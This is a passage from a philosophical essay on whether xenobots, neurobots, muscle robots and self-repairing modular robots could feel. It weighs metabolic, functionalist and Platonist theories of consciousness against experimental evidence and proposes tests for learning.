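*Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* deals with this by adding a second level. In its model, a cell's outer membrane is its "primary nanobrain", and the experience of the whole organism is a "supra-cellular consciousness". A xenobot would have experience at this second level only if something joined its cells in the right way.

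Electrical signals might link a xenobot's cells. Tiny channels connect the skin cells of a young *Xenopus* tadpole, and a hard poke sets off an electrical pulse that spreads from cell to cell across the skin without nerves. If a xenobot's skin does the same, one event could change the voltage of nearly every cell on its surface almost at once, which would fit Lane's theory.

The type of muscle would matter too. A sheet of heart cells beating together might count as one unit. A skeletal muscle fibre has a single outer membrane, so on these views it might be a single subject, although the myoblasts that fused to form it would have been separate subjects.

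It is hard to see what evidence could count against the view that every cell feels. When a surgeon cuts numbed skin, thousands of cells die and the patient feels nothing. A supporter of Reber's theory can say that the cells suffered and the patient didn't notice. That may be true, but if no observation could show otherwise, experiments on xenobots cannot test the theory.

### What feeling might require besides life

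Simona Ginsburg, a neurobiologist, and Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary theorist, propose that a certain kind of learning is a sign that feeling has evolved. They call it unlimited associative learning, because an animal that has it can keep forming new associations between almost any of the things it can sense and do. For example, a rat can learn that a tone and a light together predict a shock, although neither does alone. It can then learn that a certain smell predicts the tone and light. It can also connect a signal with a shock that comes only after a pause, and revise that association if the signal later predicts food.

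To learn in this way, an animal has to combine sights and sounds into one event, hold the event in memory across the pause, and compare shocks and food on a common scale. It also has to distinguish what it did from what happened to it. Ginsburg and Jablonka think a system with all these abilities is already minimally conscious. They find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

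This learning is evidence of feeling, but its absence doesn't prove that feeling is absent, since people with severe amnesia still feel pain. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore give no reason to think that a xenobot or a dish of muscle feels, but they don't rule it out.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives metabolism a larger role. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he treats the way a living cell actively maintains itself as the beginning of a distinction between self and world. But he thinks animal experience also depends on nervous systems, which tie a body's many cells together so that it senses and acts as one, and which produce rhythms of electrical activity across large parts of the brain. A xenobot has a metabolism but no nervous system, so it would have only part of what Godfrey-Smith thinks feeling depends on.

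Damasio thinks, more specifically, that feelings arise when a nervous system maps the state of its own body. He denies that bacteria have feelings, although they sense things and respond appropriately. This view is compatible with his proposal for soft robots full of sensors. A xenobot has a living body but no map of it, and the Northwestern walker maps only its muscle's movement.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has a more practical aim. He wants to know when the evidence is good enough to justify taking precautions. In 2021, he and colleagues reviewed research on crabs, octopuses and their relatives for the British government, using eight criteria:

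1. The animal has receptors that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the damage receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals in its own body change how it responds to damage.
5. It weighs damage against reward. Hermit crabs, for example, put up with more electric shock before they abandon a good shell than a poor one.
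6. It protects or tends its wounds in a flexible way.
7. It learns by association, and does not merely become more or less responsive to a repeated stimulus.
8. It seeks out painkillers when it is injured.

No single criterion proves that an animal feels pain, but each one met makes it more likely, and several together make a strong case. A plain xenobot fails the second and third criteria because it has no brain. Its cells react to ATP, but nobody has shown that they have dedicated damage receptors, and there is no good evidence that a plain xenobot meets any of the other criteria.

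Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the system to design precautions. Plain xenobots do not seem to qualify. He calls a system an "investigation priority" if it falls short now but might qualify after more research. Living machines with nerve cells are the most likely to belong in this second category.

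### Muscle robots with motor neurons

Engineers add neurons to muscle robots because animals use nervous systems to coordinate complex movements and adapt them to their surroundings. *Development of 3D neuromuscular bioactuators* describes a swimmer whose muscle contracted when engineers stimulated motor neurons growing alongside it. The neurons and muscle also influence each other's development through chemical signals and physical contact, so they depend on each other to some degree, unlike the muscle and its gel or plastic skeleton.

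Motor neurons do little to make feeling more likely, because they carry signals to muscle. Pain depends on nerves that carry signals from the body's tissues, and on what happens to those signals afterwards. A person with a severed spinal cord still has living motor neurons for the legs. If a doctor scratches the sole of the foot, the leg may jerk back, but the person feels nothing in it.

A robot that also had sensory neurons might jerk away from damage without an engineer's help, but it would still resemble the leg more than the person. For Damasio, the sensory signals would have to contribute to a map of the robot's condition. Birch's criteria require a region that combines those signals with other information.

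Some engineers have built robots from nerves and muscle that they removed from an animal together and kept connected. *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues, 2024) cites one made with tissue from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Whether such a robot can feel is a more pressing question than it is for robots with lab-grown motor neurons, because the slug's circuit evolved to control a whole animal. If the slug could feel, it would matter which parts of its nervous system feeling required and whether the engineers had taken them.

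### Frog-cell bodies with nerve cells

Cells from an animal cap become nerve cells instead of skin if they stay apart for about three hours. Fotowat and colleagues used this to make the nerve cells for their neurobots. They separated the cells of roughly 50 caps, waited, let the cells clump together, and put the clumps inside fresh caps.

Any difference between a neurobot and a plain xenobot could be due to the surgery or the extra cells. To test this, the team made "sham" neurobots the same way but let the loose cells clump within 30 minutes, too soon for them to become nerves. The shams were about the same size and shape as plain xenobots, while the neurobots were larger and longer, so nerve growth is a good explanation of the neurobots' shape.

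Stains showed that the implanted cells had grown the long fibres of neurons and probably synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. The team also gave some of the cells a protein that glows when calcium enters, as it does when a neuron fires. The cells were active in every neurobot the team recorded. Distant groups sometimes lit up together, which might mean they were connected, but Fotowat and colleagues acknowledge that it could be chance.

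The evidence that the neurons affect movement is weaker. The team measured each path's complexity by counting the separate rhythms in it. A xenobot that does not move scores 0, one that circles steadily scores 1, and one that also varies the size of its circles scores more. Neurobots scored higher than plain xenobots (*p* = 0.039). But the shams also scored somewhat higher, though not significantly, so the team concludes that nerve signals cannot explain all of the increase.

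Neurobots also spent less time idle (*p* = 0.037), and on this measure the shams resembled plain xenobots. Total distance, average speed, acceleration and the area covered did not differ significantly. The two positive results may reflect a single difference, because a body that never moves scores zero on both. Six plain xenobots never moved, compared with one neurobot. If nothing differed between the groups, six independent comparisons would give at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

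The team then tried pentylenetetrazole, a drug that causes seizures in animals. It blocks receptors for GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons. They filmed 16 neurobots and 16 plain xenobots in three successive dishes of ordinary liquid and then in a dish with the drug. If the neurons helped steer the neurobots, the drug should have changed their movements more than the xenobots'.

All but two of the plain xenobots, which have no neurons, moved in simpler paths than before (*p* = 0.009). The neurobots varied. More of them switched to more complex paths than to simpler ones, but their average did not change significantly. The two groups responded differently (*p* = 0.01). The team moved another eight of each kind to a fourth dish without the drug and found no such difference, so handling does not explain the result.

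Fotowat and colleagues think the neurons may have counteracted the drug's effect on the skin. But differences in the skin could also explain the neurobots' response. Cells that release mucus have GABA receptors, which is probably how the drug affected the plain xenobots. Neurobots have fewer ciliated cells for their size, and a gene for a component of mucus was less active in them. The team apparently did not give the drug to any shams, which would have helped show whether the implant alone altered the response. Neurobots with more nerve growth also did not move in more complex ways.

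A more direct experiment would give the neurons a light-sensitive channel, like the one in MIT's swimming strip, and use light to switch them on and off in the same neurobot. The team suggests tracking tiny beads in the water at the same time to see how the cilia move it. If the flow changed every time the light came on, but never in neurobots without the channel, the neurons would be controlling the cilia. Nobody has shown that a tadpole's nerves control the cilia on its skin, so this would be a new connection.

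Such control would still not amount to feeling. The neurons would influence the body, but they might receive no information about its condition. Godfrey-Smith would also want to know whether the neurons produced large-scale organized activity. The neurobots are small even by the standards of simple animals. Of two that Fotowat and colleagues traced, one had 40 nerve endings and the other 327. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, wired in nearly the same way in every individual, and it can learn to avoid the smell of harmful bacteria. Scientists disagree about whether even this worm feels anything.

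The team found that genes that normally help the frog's eye detect and process light, including the one for rhodopsin, were much more active in neurobots than in plain xenobots or shams. The team has not yet checked whether the cells make the corresponding proteins. If neurobots respond to light, experimenters could use it as a harmless signal in tests of learning.

### Testing living machines for memory and learning

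"Memory" can mean much less than learning. In the experiment with a colour-changing protein, ten xenobots swam for two hours over a surface with one spot of violet light. Three turned from green to red, according to the University of Vermont's *Scientists create next generation living robots*. Their colour recorded where they had been in the way a suntan records exposure to the sun.

The traces that ATP and embryo extract left in xenobots are more interesting, because nobody had added a recording device. Cowing reports that the exposures also altered the pattern of calcium signals across the body. Since each substance left its own traces, the xenobots could in some sense discriminate between the two. But lasting, distinctive traces don't by themselves show learning, since bruises and burns can leave them on skin that hasn't learned anything.

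For an organism to learn, a past event must change how it responds to a later one. In *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (2021), the psychologist Abramson and the biologist Levin explain how to test for learning in bodies with no brain or familiar senses. They advise starting with the simplest kinds of learning. The table applies their main categories to a xenobot.

| Kind of learning | What a xenobot would do | What a positive result would show about feeling |
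|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Respond less to a harmless vibration after many repeats | Almost nothing, since single cells do this |
| Sensitization | Respond more to a vibration after a strong electrical pulse | Very little, since injured tissue can become more reactive |
| Classical conditioning | Respond to a vibration that has come before a pulse | A little, and more if the signals are new, combined or separated by a pause |
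| Instrumental conditioning | Repeat a movement that brought nutrients or stopped a pulse | Somewhat more, especially if it adapts when the results change |

Abramson and Levin wrote that the learning capacity of xenobots was "as yet unknown". The work on ATP and extract has since provided evidence of memory, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test of conditioning in a xenobot or neurobot. Levin told Craig, in *Michael Levin*, that his group had "found memory and learning capacity in cells and tissues". That claim is broader, and could be true even if no whole xenobot had learned anything.

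Habituation would be the easiest to test, because xenobots already respond to vibration. An experimenter could repeat the vibration until the response faded, then apply a different stimulus, such as a touch, and try the vibration again. If the response came back, tiredness or damage alone would not explain why it had faded.

The single-celled *Stentor*, which habituates to repeated jolts, shows why habituation would be weak evidence of feeling. After a rest, it habituates faster the second time, even if its response has recovered in between. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) found that drugs that stop the cell from making proteins speed up habituation, whereas in animals they have the opposite effect. Similar behaviour can therefore have different causes. If a xenobot habituated, each of its cells might be doing so separately.

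Conditioning would be more informative, but it needs more careful controls. Suppose an experimenter plays two pitches of vibration in a random order, and follows only one of them with a mild electrical pulse. Later, both pitches occur without the pulse. If *R*₊ is the response to the pitch that used to predict the pulse and *R*₋ the response to the other, the amount learned is

*D* = *R*₊ − *R*₋

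The high pitch should be the warning for half the xenobots and the low pitch for the other half, in case one pitch affects them more regardless of training. Comparing two signals in the same xenobot also helps control for the slow drift in swimming speed that Le and colleagues found, since the drift should affect both responses about equally. Another group should receive the same number of pulses at random times. If this group reacted to the vibrations in the same way, the pulses would merely have made the xenobots more sensitive.

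Even a clear result would not settle whether the xenobot felt the pulse. Rats with a severed spinal cord can learn to keep a hind leg raised if lowering it brings a shock, although no signal from the leg reaches the brain. People can learn to blink at a tone that comes just before a puff of air to the eye, without realising that the two are connected. Several experiments suggest that people must notice the connection to learn this if there is a pause between the tone and the puff, although other researchers disagree. Ginsburg and Jablonka therefore have good reason to rely on richer learning than simple conditioning.

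Birch's fifth criterion suggests a test that connects feeling more closely with stakes. An experimenter could place nutrients beyond an area where neurobots receive a pulse, and vary the pulse's strength. If neurobots with plenty of yolk stayed away, while those short of it crossed when the pulse was weak but not when it was strong, they would be weighing hunger against damage, or doing something very like it. A theorist could still explain this as two chemical signals competing to control the cilia. But scientists accept similar evidence from hermit crabs, so they would need a reason to dismiss it in neurobots. One reason might be that crabs also meet several of the other criteria.

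### How ethicists handle the doubt

Coghlan and Leins wrote about xenobots in 2020, when the only ones were made of skin and heart muscle. They saw little reason to think that a body with no nervous system could be sentient, but accepted that the question might become serious for more complex versions. Fotowat and colleagues' neurobots are a step towards such versions.

Something might have moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, without being sentient. Some environmental ethicists hold that every living thing has a good of its own and deserves some consideration. On this view, a xenobot would have a modest moral status whether or not it felt anything. The bacteria that its makers kill with antibiotics added to the water would have the same status, so the status could hardly be strong enough to rule out the experiments.

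Mestre and colleagues found that ethicists and engineers had paid little attention to muscle robots and similar machines. In a May 2023 search, they found 1,648 publications on these machines. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant. The team acknowledges that this count would miss a paper that discussed ethics only in its main text.

In one of their imagined cases, household robots have living muscle and nerves. The robots cannot speak, but each year's model contains more kinds of tissue, and owners begin to wonder whether the robots feel pain. A virtue ethicist might recommend treating them gently, partly because cruelty to something that might feel is bad for a person's character. This advice is useful because it applies whether or not the robots are sentient, but for the same reason it doesn't help owners find out whether they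 are.

Mestre and colleagues also apply Jonas's ethics, concluding that in his view the robots would have value in themselves because they are alive, and people would have a duty to protect them. But if only the muscle metabolized, Jonas's argument would support a duty only to the muscle, and people would have the same duty to muscle in a dish.

Mestre and colleagues recommend that researchers include an ethics statement in their papers, as many do at artificial intelligence conferences. They also recommend that universities adapt their existing review boards, and that the field work towards an international framework and involve the public early. Possible rules include compulsory assessments of ethical impact and "guidelines for the humane treatment of potentially sentient biorobots". The team wants to avoid needless bureaucracy, and warns that politicians may impose blunt restrictions if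 scientists do not act before the public panics.

These proposals do not specify how much evidence would make a robot "potentially sentient", but Birch's categories could help. A review board could allow work on plain muscle and skin without special precautions, and ask anyone adding nerve cells to report signs such as damage receptors, organized nerve activity or associative learning. If several appeared together, the board could require anaesthetics or limit the amount of nerve tissue.

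Testing a few individuals might not be enough. Mestre and colleagues point out that two living robots built by the same process may differ, and the nerve networks of neurobots do vary. A board that cleared one neurobot would therefore learn only a limited amount about the next.

Existing rules fit such cases poorly. The animal-care committee at Tufts approved the neurobot experiments, which used many frog embryos, but such committees developed their standards for animals, not for bodies built from animal cells. British law on animal experiments protects a tadpole once it can feed itself. Feeding is a convenient sign of development in a tadpole, but a neurobot has no mouth and would never reach that stage, however complex its nervous system became.

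## Whether living matter or its organisation does the work

A strip of mouse muscle in a dish is as alive as a neurobot or a kitten. If living matter is enough for affect, the strip already feels something, and so does a donor heart on its way to a patient. Most defenders of metabolic views would reject that and say the cells must also be organised so that they maintain one another and the whole body acts on its own condition. On that view, organisation separates the kitten from the strip, and an engineer can ask whether some non-living material could be organised the same way.

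A defender of the metabolic view can reply that feeling needs both living matter and its organisation, as a fire needs both fuel and oxygen. The muscle strip has the matter without the organisation, and a silicon robot could at best have the organisation without the matter. This reply is consistent, and it implies that the muscle strip does not feel. But the defender still has to explain what living matter contributes to feeling, whereas chemists can explain what oxygen does in a fire.

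### Roles and the materials that fill them

The philosopher Ned Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than a system's inputs and outputs, according to the podcast Mindscape. In a 2025 paper he distinguished roles, which are patterns of causes and effects such as keeping time, from the realizers that carry them out, such as a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Many theories of consciousness describe only roles. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block thinks they neglect the possibility that consciousness also requires the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations.

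A functionalist can reply that those mechanisms have roles of their own. For example, a channel in a neuron's membrane opens at certain voltages, and an engineer might build a part that does the same. Block admits that the argument can move down a level in this way, but he thinks it must eventually reach something that is not a computation. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that a particular material is needed, since a clock can keep time with either brass or quartz parts. Block's distinction allows for the view that the material matters, but a defender of that view still has to find the level at which it makes a difference to feeling.

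Seth allows two readings of his view. Consciousness may depend on intrinsic properties of living material, or on functions that include the material by definition, as digestion includes food. He does not choose between them. If finer-grained functions turn out to explain metabolism and autopoiesis, he writes, "then so be it", because life would still matter. He also rejects "carbon chauvinism", the claim that only carbon-based life can be conscious.

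Someone who takes the functional reading accepts the second half of the dilemma. If living material matters because of what it does, another material that did the same would serve as well, and Seth could call a machine made of it alive. That is reasonable, but he would need a definition of life that doesn't depend on feeling. Otherwise nobody could refute the claim that only living things feel, because its defenders could declare any feeling machine alive. Seth leaves the definition of life for another time.

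Bishop and Nasuto also concede that artificial consciousness might be possible, although they think consciousness depends on self-organising physical processes grounded in metabolism. They quote Searle, who believed a machine could think if it had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". They also quote Alexander Lerchner, whose 2026 critique of computational theories allows that a non-biological system could have the necessary physical properties. If those properties include metabolism, an artificial system would need an artificial metabolism, and it is unclear whether that would have to be chemical.

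One can also deny that computers feel without claiming that feeling requires life. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) cites evidence from neuroscience that intelligence is not enough for subjective experience. But Tononi's theory, integrated information theory, ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another. Seth notes that, if the theory is right, conventional AI is not on a path to consciousness, but a machine made of any material could be conscious if it had the right internal connections.

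### Replacing a robot part by part

In a thought experiment, engineers take a small walking robot with motors, a pump, a metal frame, a fuel tank and a control chip, and replace one part at a time with living tissue that maintains itself.

| Robot | Latest replacement | What it adds | Who could say that stakes begin here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muscle for the motors | Part of the robot metabolizes | Jonas, for each muscle cell |
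| 2 | A heart for the pump | The living tissue has to work to keep itself supplied | Someone who requires only precariousness |
| 3 | Bone and tendon for the frame | Muscle, heart and bone help to rebuild one another | Someone who requires closure among some of the parts |
| 4 | A gut and liver for the tank | The robot turns food into its own body | Jonas, for the robot as a whole |
| 5 | Nerve tissue for the chip | The controller and the body keep each other alive | Bishop and Nasuto |

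Di Paolo could choose robot 4 or robot 5, depending on whether a chip can belong to an adaptive living system. Seth could also choose either, depending on whether a chip can belong to an autopoietic system, but for him even robot 5 would meet only a necessary condition for consciousness. Lane and Reber would say that robot 1 already contains cells that feel.

Suppose the chip in robot 4 does everything the nerve tissue does in robot 5. It measures the sugar and oxygen in the blood, slows the legs when sugar runs low, and steers the robot to food. If the chip failed, the muscle, heart, bone and gut would all die. Bishop and Nasuto would apparently have to say that robot 4 has nothing at stake, because its own activity does not produce or maintain its controller. That is hard to accept, because the robot can starve to death.

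But even if robot 4 has something at stake, it may not feel hungry. The chip does all the sensing and deciding, so any hunger would presumably depend on the chip. The argument from stakes gives a reason to think that a feeling thing needs a body it can lose, but not that its controller must also be alive. Defending that second claim takes something like Seth's argument that a neuron's signals are inseparable from the work of keeping itself alive. His argument is much less secure than the observation that animals can die.

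The order of the replacements also matters. If the engineers had replaced the controller first, their first robot would have resembled the wheeled one that Warwick and colleagues steered with rat neurons. Nerve tissue does not give that robot a body of its own to maintain, but in robot 5 it completes such a body. Since the same tissue can contribute so little or so much, its contribution must depend a good deal on how the system is organised.

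There is also no obvious point at which replacing an animal's living parts with artificial ones would stop it feeling. A vet who had given a kitten an artificial hip and then an artificial heart would still need to anaesthetise it for the next operation.

There may be no first robot with something at stake, because stakes could increase gradually as more of the robot comes to depend on its own activity. This does little harm to a metabolic view, since robots at opposite ends of a gradual scale can still clearly differ. Today's muscle robots are all near the low end.

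It is harder to see how feeling could begin gradually. Even a faint pain is felt, and a state halfway between feeling something and feeling nothing is difficult to imagine. Seth assumes that there is a fact of the matter about whether something is conscious. If so, and if robot 5 feels while the all-metal robot does not, one of the five replacements must have introduced feeling. A steady increase in self-maintenance doesn't explain why it would be one replacement rather than another. A metabolic theorist therefore needs either a threshold or an account of borderline feeling, and none of the theories discussed so far has a well-supported version of either.

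### Material turnover without chemistry

Engineers at Columbia University have built robots that can exchange their parts without containing any living tissue. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, set two conditions for a robot to count as having a metabolism:

1. It must grow using only its own abilities, although other robots made of the same components may help.
2. It may take in only energy and material, and the material must come as robots or robot parts of the kinds it already uses.

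The robots consist of bars called Truss Links. Each has its own battery, weighs 280 grams, and can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm. Magnets at the ends let the bars join at almost any angle. A single link can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, three links formed a triangle and three others formed a star. The two shapes joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster down a gentle slope.

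The robot can also replace a part. When a link's battery runs low, the link contracts and pulls in its magnets, so it lets go of its neighbours. In one demonstration, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link and dropped its "dead" walking stick. It then toppled twice to get into position, lifted the fresh link and walked on.

A person directed all of this from a keyboard. The team also had to build a course with slopes, a ledge and an obstacle for the robot to lean on while it folded. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth try. They then ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. In 44.3 per cent of the runs, the links formed the flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron, but they never formed the tetrahedron.

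Wyder and colleagues hope that later versions of the robot will control themselves. If one did, and replaced every link as it wore out, it would still be a tetrahedron after all its original material was gone. That closely matches Jonas's description of an organism as a form that outlasts its matter. A found link also passes his test for food, since it becomes part of the robot.

This robot would even be precarious in a way that a robot vacuum cleaner is not. If it stopped replacing its links, their batteries would run down, they would let go and the robot would fall apart. But the links let go only because engineers programmed them to. Their permanent magnets need no power to hold on, so without that instruction the robot could keep its shape for years with dead batteries, whereas no one can reprogram a starved cell to keep its membrane working.

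The robot fails mainly on closure, because it can move a new link into place but cannot build one, and the other links do nothing to maintain the new link's motors or battery. Getting a part ready-made need not matter in itself. A transplanted heart also arrives ready-made, but the patient's body then keeps rebuilding it, whereas a Truss Link starts to wear out as soon as the robot uses it.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a more independent machine in *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (The Splintered Mind, 2026). His solar-powered robot looks for sunlight, checks its parts for defects and orders snap-together components to rebuild them. He argues that it would have at least a minimal form of autopoiesis. Seth replied that the robot depends on its surroundings for ready-made components. Schwitzgebel answered that people do too, since they cannot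 make some amino acids and vitamins and must get them from food.

The comparison is fair, but there is a large gap between an amino acid and a motor. An amino acid cannot contract, and muscle can do so only because the body has built amino acids into proteins and the proteins into filaments, whereas the motor already works when it is supplied. Schwitzgebel accepts that his robot does much less for itself than an animal does. He suggests replacing the sharp line between biological and non-biological with a spectrum of "biologicity", and calling systems in the middle "semi-biological". Seth agrees that a robot that made its own components from generic materials might be truly autopoietic, and adds that it would also be much closer to a living thing than any existing robot.

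Neither of them requires the process to be chemical. Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that chemistry might matter because metabolism depends on spontaneous movement at the scale of molecules. Heat keeps the molecules in a cell jostling, and the cell's machinery uses this motion. A Truss Link moves only when its motors drive it or something pushes it. This difference between cells and robots is real, but connecting it with feeling needs a further argument, and Godfrey-Smith does not claim to have proved the connection. According to The Splintered Mind, he explained on X that he had wanted to identify what might make experience understandable "in us and other animals".

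Material turnover does not require chemistry if it means only that new parts replace old ones. Closure is the more demanding condition, but its definition does not mention chemistry either. A robot that smelted metal, made its own links and repaired them could satisfy both conditions. A theorist who still denied that the robot had anything at stake would need a reason beyond self-maintenance.

### Whether any property belongs only to living things

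Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical approaches to consciousness, doubts that Seth has found a property that machines must lack. He argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses are "only contingently unique to living systems". Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI, and some new chips compute with continuous changes over time instead of separate digital steps. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", in which a program cannot be separated from the particular hardware it runs on and is lost when that hardware fails.

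Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with two bad options. They can name a property that matters and risk having to call some near-future machine alive, or they can keep switching to whatever property machines lack at the time.

The first option seems acceptable to Seth, who already allows for living machines. The second would be a serious fault, because a theory that changes whenever engineers make progress explains nothing. Theorists can avoid this fault by saying in advance what would count. Montévil and Mossio defined closure in 2015 to explain how organisms work, and theorists can apply that definition to any new robot without adjusting it to get the desired result.

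Kleiner proposes a different solution, which adapts Hilary Putnam's 1967 definition of computational functionalism. Putnam described organisms as a kind of simple computer. Kleiner allows any mathematical description instead. In his broad sense, functionalism is true if three conditions hold:

1. Everything capable of pain fits a description of a certain kind, and fitting it is what being capable of pain consists in.
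2. Nothing capable of pain can be divided into parts that each fit such a description.
3. For each such description, there is a set of sensory inputs that causes pain in whatever fits it, and nothing else does.

On Kleiner's definition, biological naturalism is true if no description meets all three conditions. He reasons that engineers need a description of whatever they build, so if no description captures what makes something conscious, no design can make what they build conscious.

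That reasoning has a gap when applied to living machines. Blackiston had no mathematical description of a frog cell when he made xenobots. He cut and stacked the tissue and relied on the cells' own behaviour for the rest. Kleiner's definition would therefore not rule out feeling in a xenobot, even though people had built it.

Kleiner's definition also excludes one of the readings that Seth accepts. Suppose a functional description fitted all feeling things, and only living things could satisfy it. Seth would say that life mattered, but under this definition biological naturalism would be false. The second condition, which Putnam included so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain, causes a different problem. If Reber is right that cells feel, then a person in pain consists of parts that can also feel pain. Functionalism would then fail the second condition, and biological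 naturalism would be true by definition, even if the right silicon machine could feel.

Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two kinds in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither convincing. According to the first, consciousness requires some ability that ordinary computers cannot achieve because they lack something biological, such as metabolism. Schwitzgebel doubts this because computers are fast enough to imitate many non-digital processes, and because many abilities that scientists connect with consciousness, such as monitoring one's own states, look achievable. Someone who accepts the first view and thinks frogs are conscious would have to say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog in the required ability.

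On the second kind, a computer could match the frog and still feel nothing, because it is made of the wrong material. Schwitzgebel has two objections. The first, which he developed with Jeremy Pober, is that intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere from many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with Earth's chemistry were conscious. This is a good argument against carbon chauvinism but a weaker one against a metabolic view. Aliens that evolved would presumably also have to keep themselves alive, so they could all meet the five conditions whatever they were made of.

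His second objection is that consciousness would no longer have an important psychological role if two creatures could learn, plan and cooperate equally well and only one of them was conscious. Robots 4 and 5 are a small example. If only robot 5 feels hungry, its hunger gets it to the food no better than robot 4's chip does. That would not make the hunger useless, because a cause still has its effect even if something else could have produced the same effect. The metabolic theorist can say that hunger moves robot 5 and a circuit moves robot 4, although outsiders would then be unable to tell from behaviour which robot was hungry.

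Cao, Gottlieb and Moore make a proposal that does not depend directly on metabolism. They suggest that a conscious system must have its own internal evaluations, combined with one another. In The Splintered Mind, Schwitzgebel replies that a sophisticated robot might have these, and that it is unclear why consciousness should require a system to value things rather than just register them. The second objection is much weaker for affect, because affect is by definition good or bad for the one who has it. The first still applies, since a robot might make such evaluations without metabolizing.

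### Levin on hybrids and the limits of life

Michael Levin, whose laboratory helped create xenobots and anthrobots, thinks the search for a firm limit is a mistake. Replying to Seth in *Diverse Intelligence*, he argues that "hybrids between evolved and engineered materials" and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems make it unlikely that anyone can draw a convincing one. He told Thought Economics that he isn't interested in defining life. Because embryos develop and species evolve gradually, he treats a continuum as the null hypothesis, which he would keep until evidence overturns it.

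Hybrids make it hard to defend an exact boundary, but a continuous series can still connect something that has a property to something that lacks it. For example, a fertilised egg cannot read at all, yet it gradually develops into a child who can. Robot 1 is also a hybrid, and its existence is compatible with the claim that a robot without any living tissue can never feel. Levin's argument is stronger against confidence about where the boundary lies than against the existence of one.

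Levin has since gone much further. In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), he asks where the abilities of newly engineered beings come from, since xenobots and anthrobots have no history of selection. His answer begins with mathematics. Some cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and one explanation is that a prime number of years makes it harder for predators with shorter cycles to synchronise with them. If so, a fact about numbers, which is not a physical object, helps explain the life of an insect. Levin proposes that such facts belong to a non-physical "Platonic space" of patterns, named after Plato's view that perfect forms exist apart from the physical world.

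Levin also claims that the patterns range from inactive ones, such as facts about triangles, to active ones that are kinds of mind. He holds that a mind is related to its body as mathematics is related to physics, and that the patterns can "ingress", or enter the physical world, through machines as well as living things. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 474*, quotes his description of living, engineered and hybrid bodies as "interfaces". In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin describes consciousness as "the view from the Platonic space into the physical world".

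This would seriously undermine metabolic views. Living matter and its organisation would only allow feeling to enter from elsewhere, not produce it, and a silicon robot might do the same.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), Levin wrote on X that this theory had "by far generated the most pushback" of all his unpopular positions. One objection is that physics, chemistry and the history of the cells already explain the abilities that puzzle him. For example, evolution never selected xenobots for pushing loose particles into heaps, but simulated xenobots do it too, and the real ones have cilia and skin that evolution did select.

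Critics also object that Levin stretches psychological words too far. Cells do adapt and solve problems in ways that many biologists once overlooked. But if that justifies saying that a gene network "learns" and a xenobot "explores", it is hard to find a reason not to attribute minds to non-living matter as well. Levin would not consider this a fault, since he wants to remove the boundary between organisms and machines. However, anyone asking whether a xenobot can suffer needs words that distinguish it from a thermostat.

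Levin's account of causes also has a problem. He borrows a test from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which *A* causes *B* if changing *A* would have changed *B*, and he thinks the patterns pass it. An experimenter can change an ordinary cause, for instance by stopping a xenobot's cilia to see whether it still swims. But nobody can stop 17 from being a prime number. An experimenter could breed cicadas with a 16-year cycle, but 17 would still be prime.

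In *A short argument on Platonic Space*, Levin (2026) defends the theory partly by its usefulness. He says he thought about the failings of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, for over 40 years and first discussed them publicly in 2025 because the ideas could by then drive new research. The theory may well lead to useful experiments, but false theories can also inspire good work. In the 1820s, Sadi Carnot discovered a basic limit on the efficiency of steam engines while wrongly treating heat as an indestructible fluid. To support Levin's theory in particular, an experiment would need a result that his theory predicts and a physical explanation does not.

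*Dialogue with Michael Levin* offers a friendlier amendment, based on Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy. It treats the forms as unchanging possibilities, and actual events select among them and make some of them real. Physical events would then explain much of what Levin attributes to the forms. Even on Levin's own version, some bodies must let in richer minds than others, or a kitten would have no more of a mind than a pebble. He would still have to say what in the kitten's body makes the difference, and the obvious candidates would again be its metabolism and its organisation.
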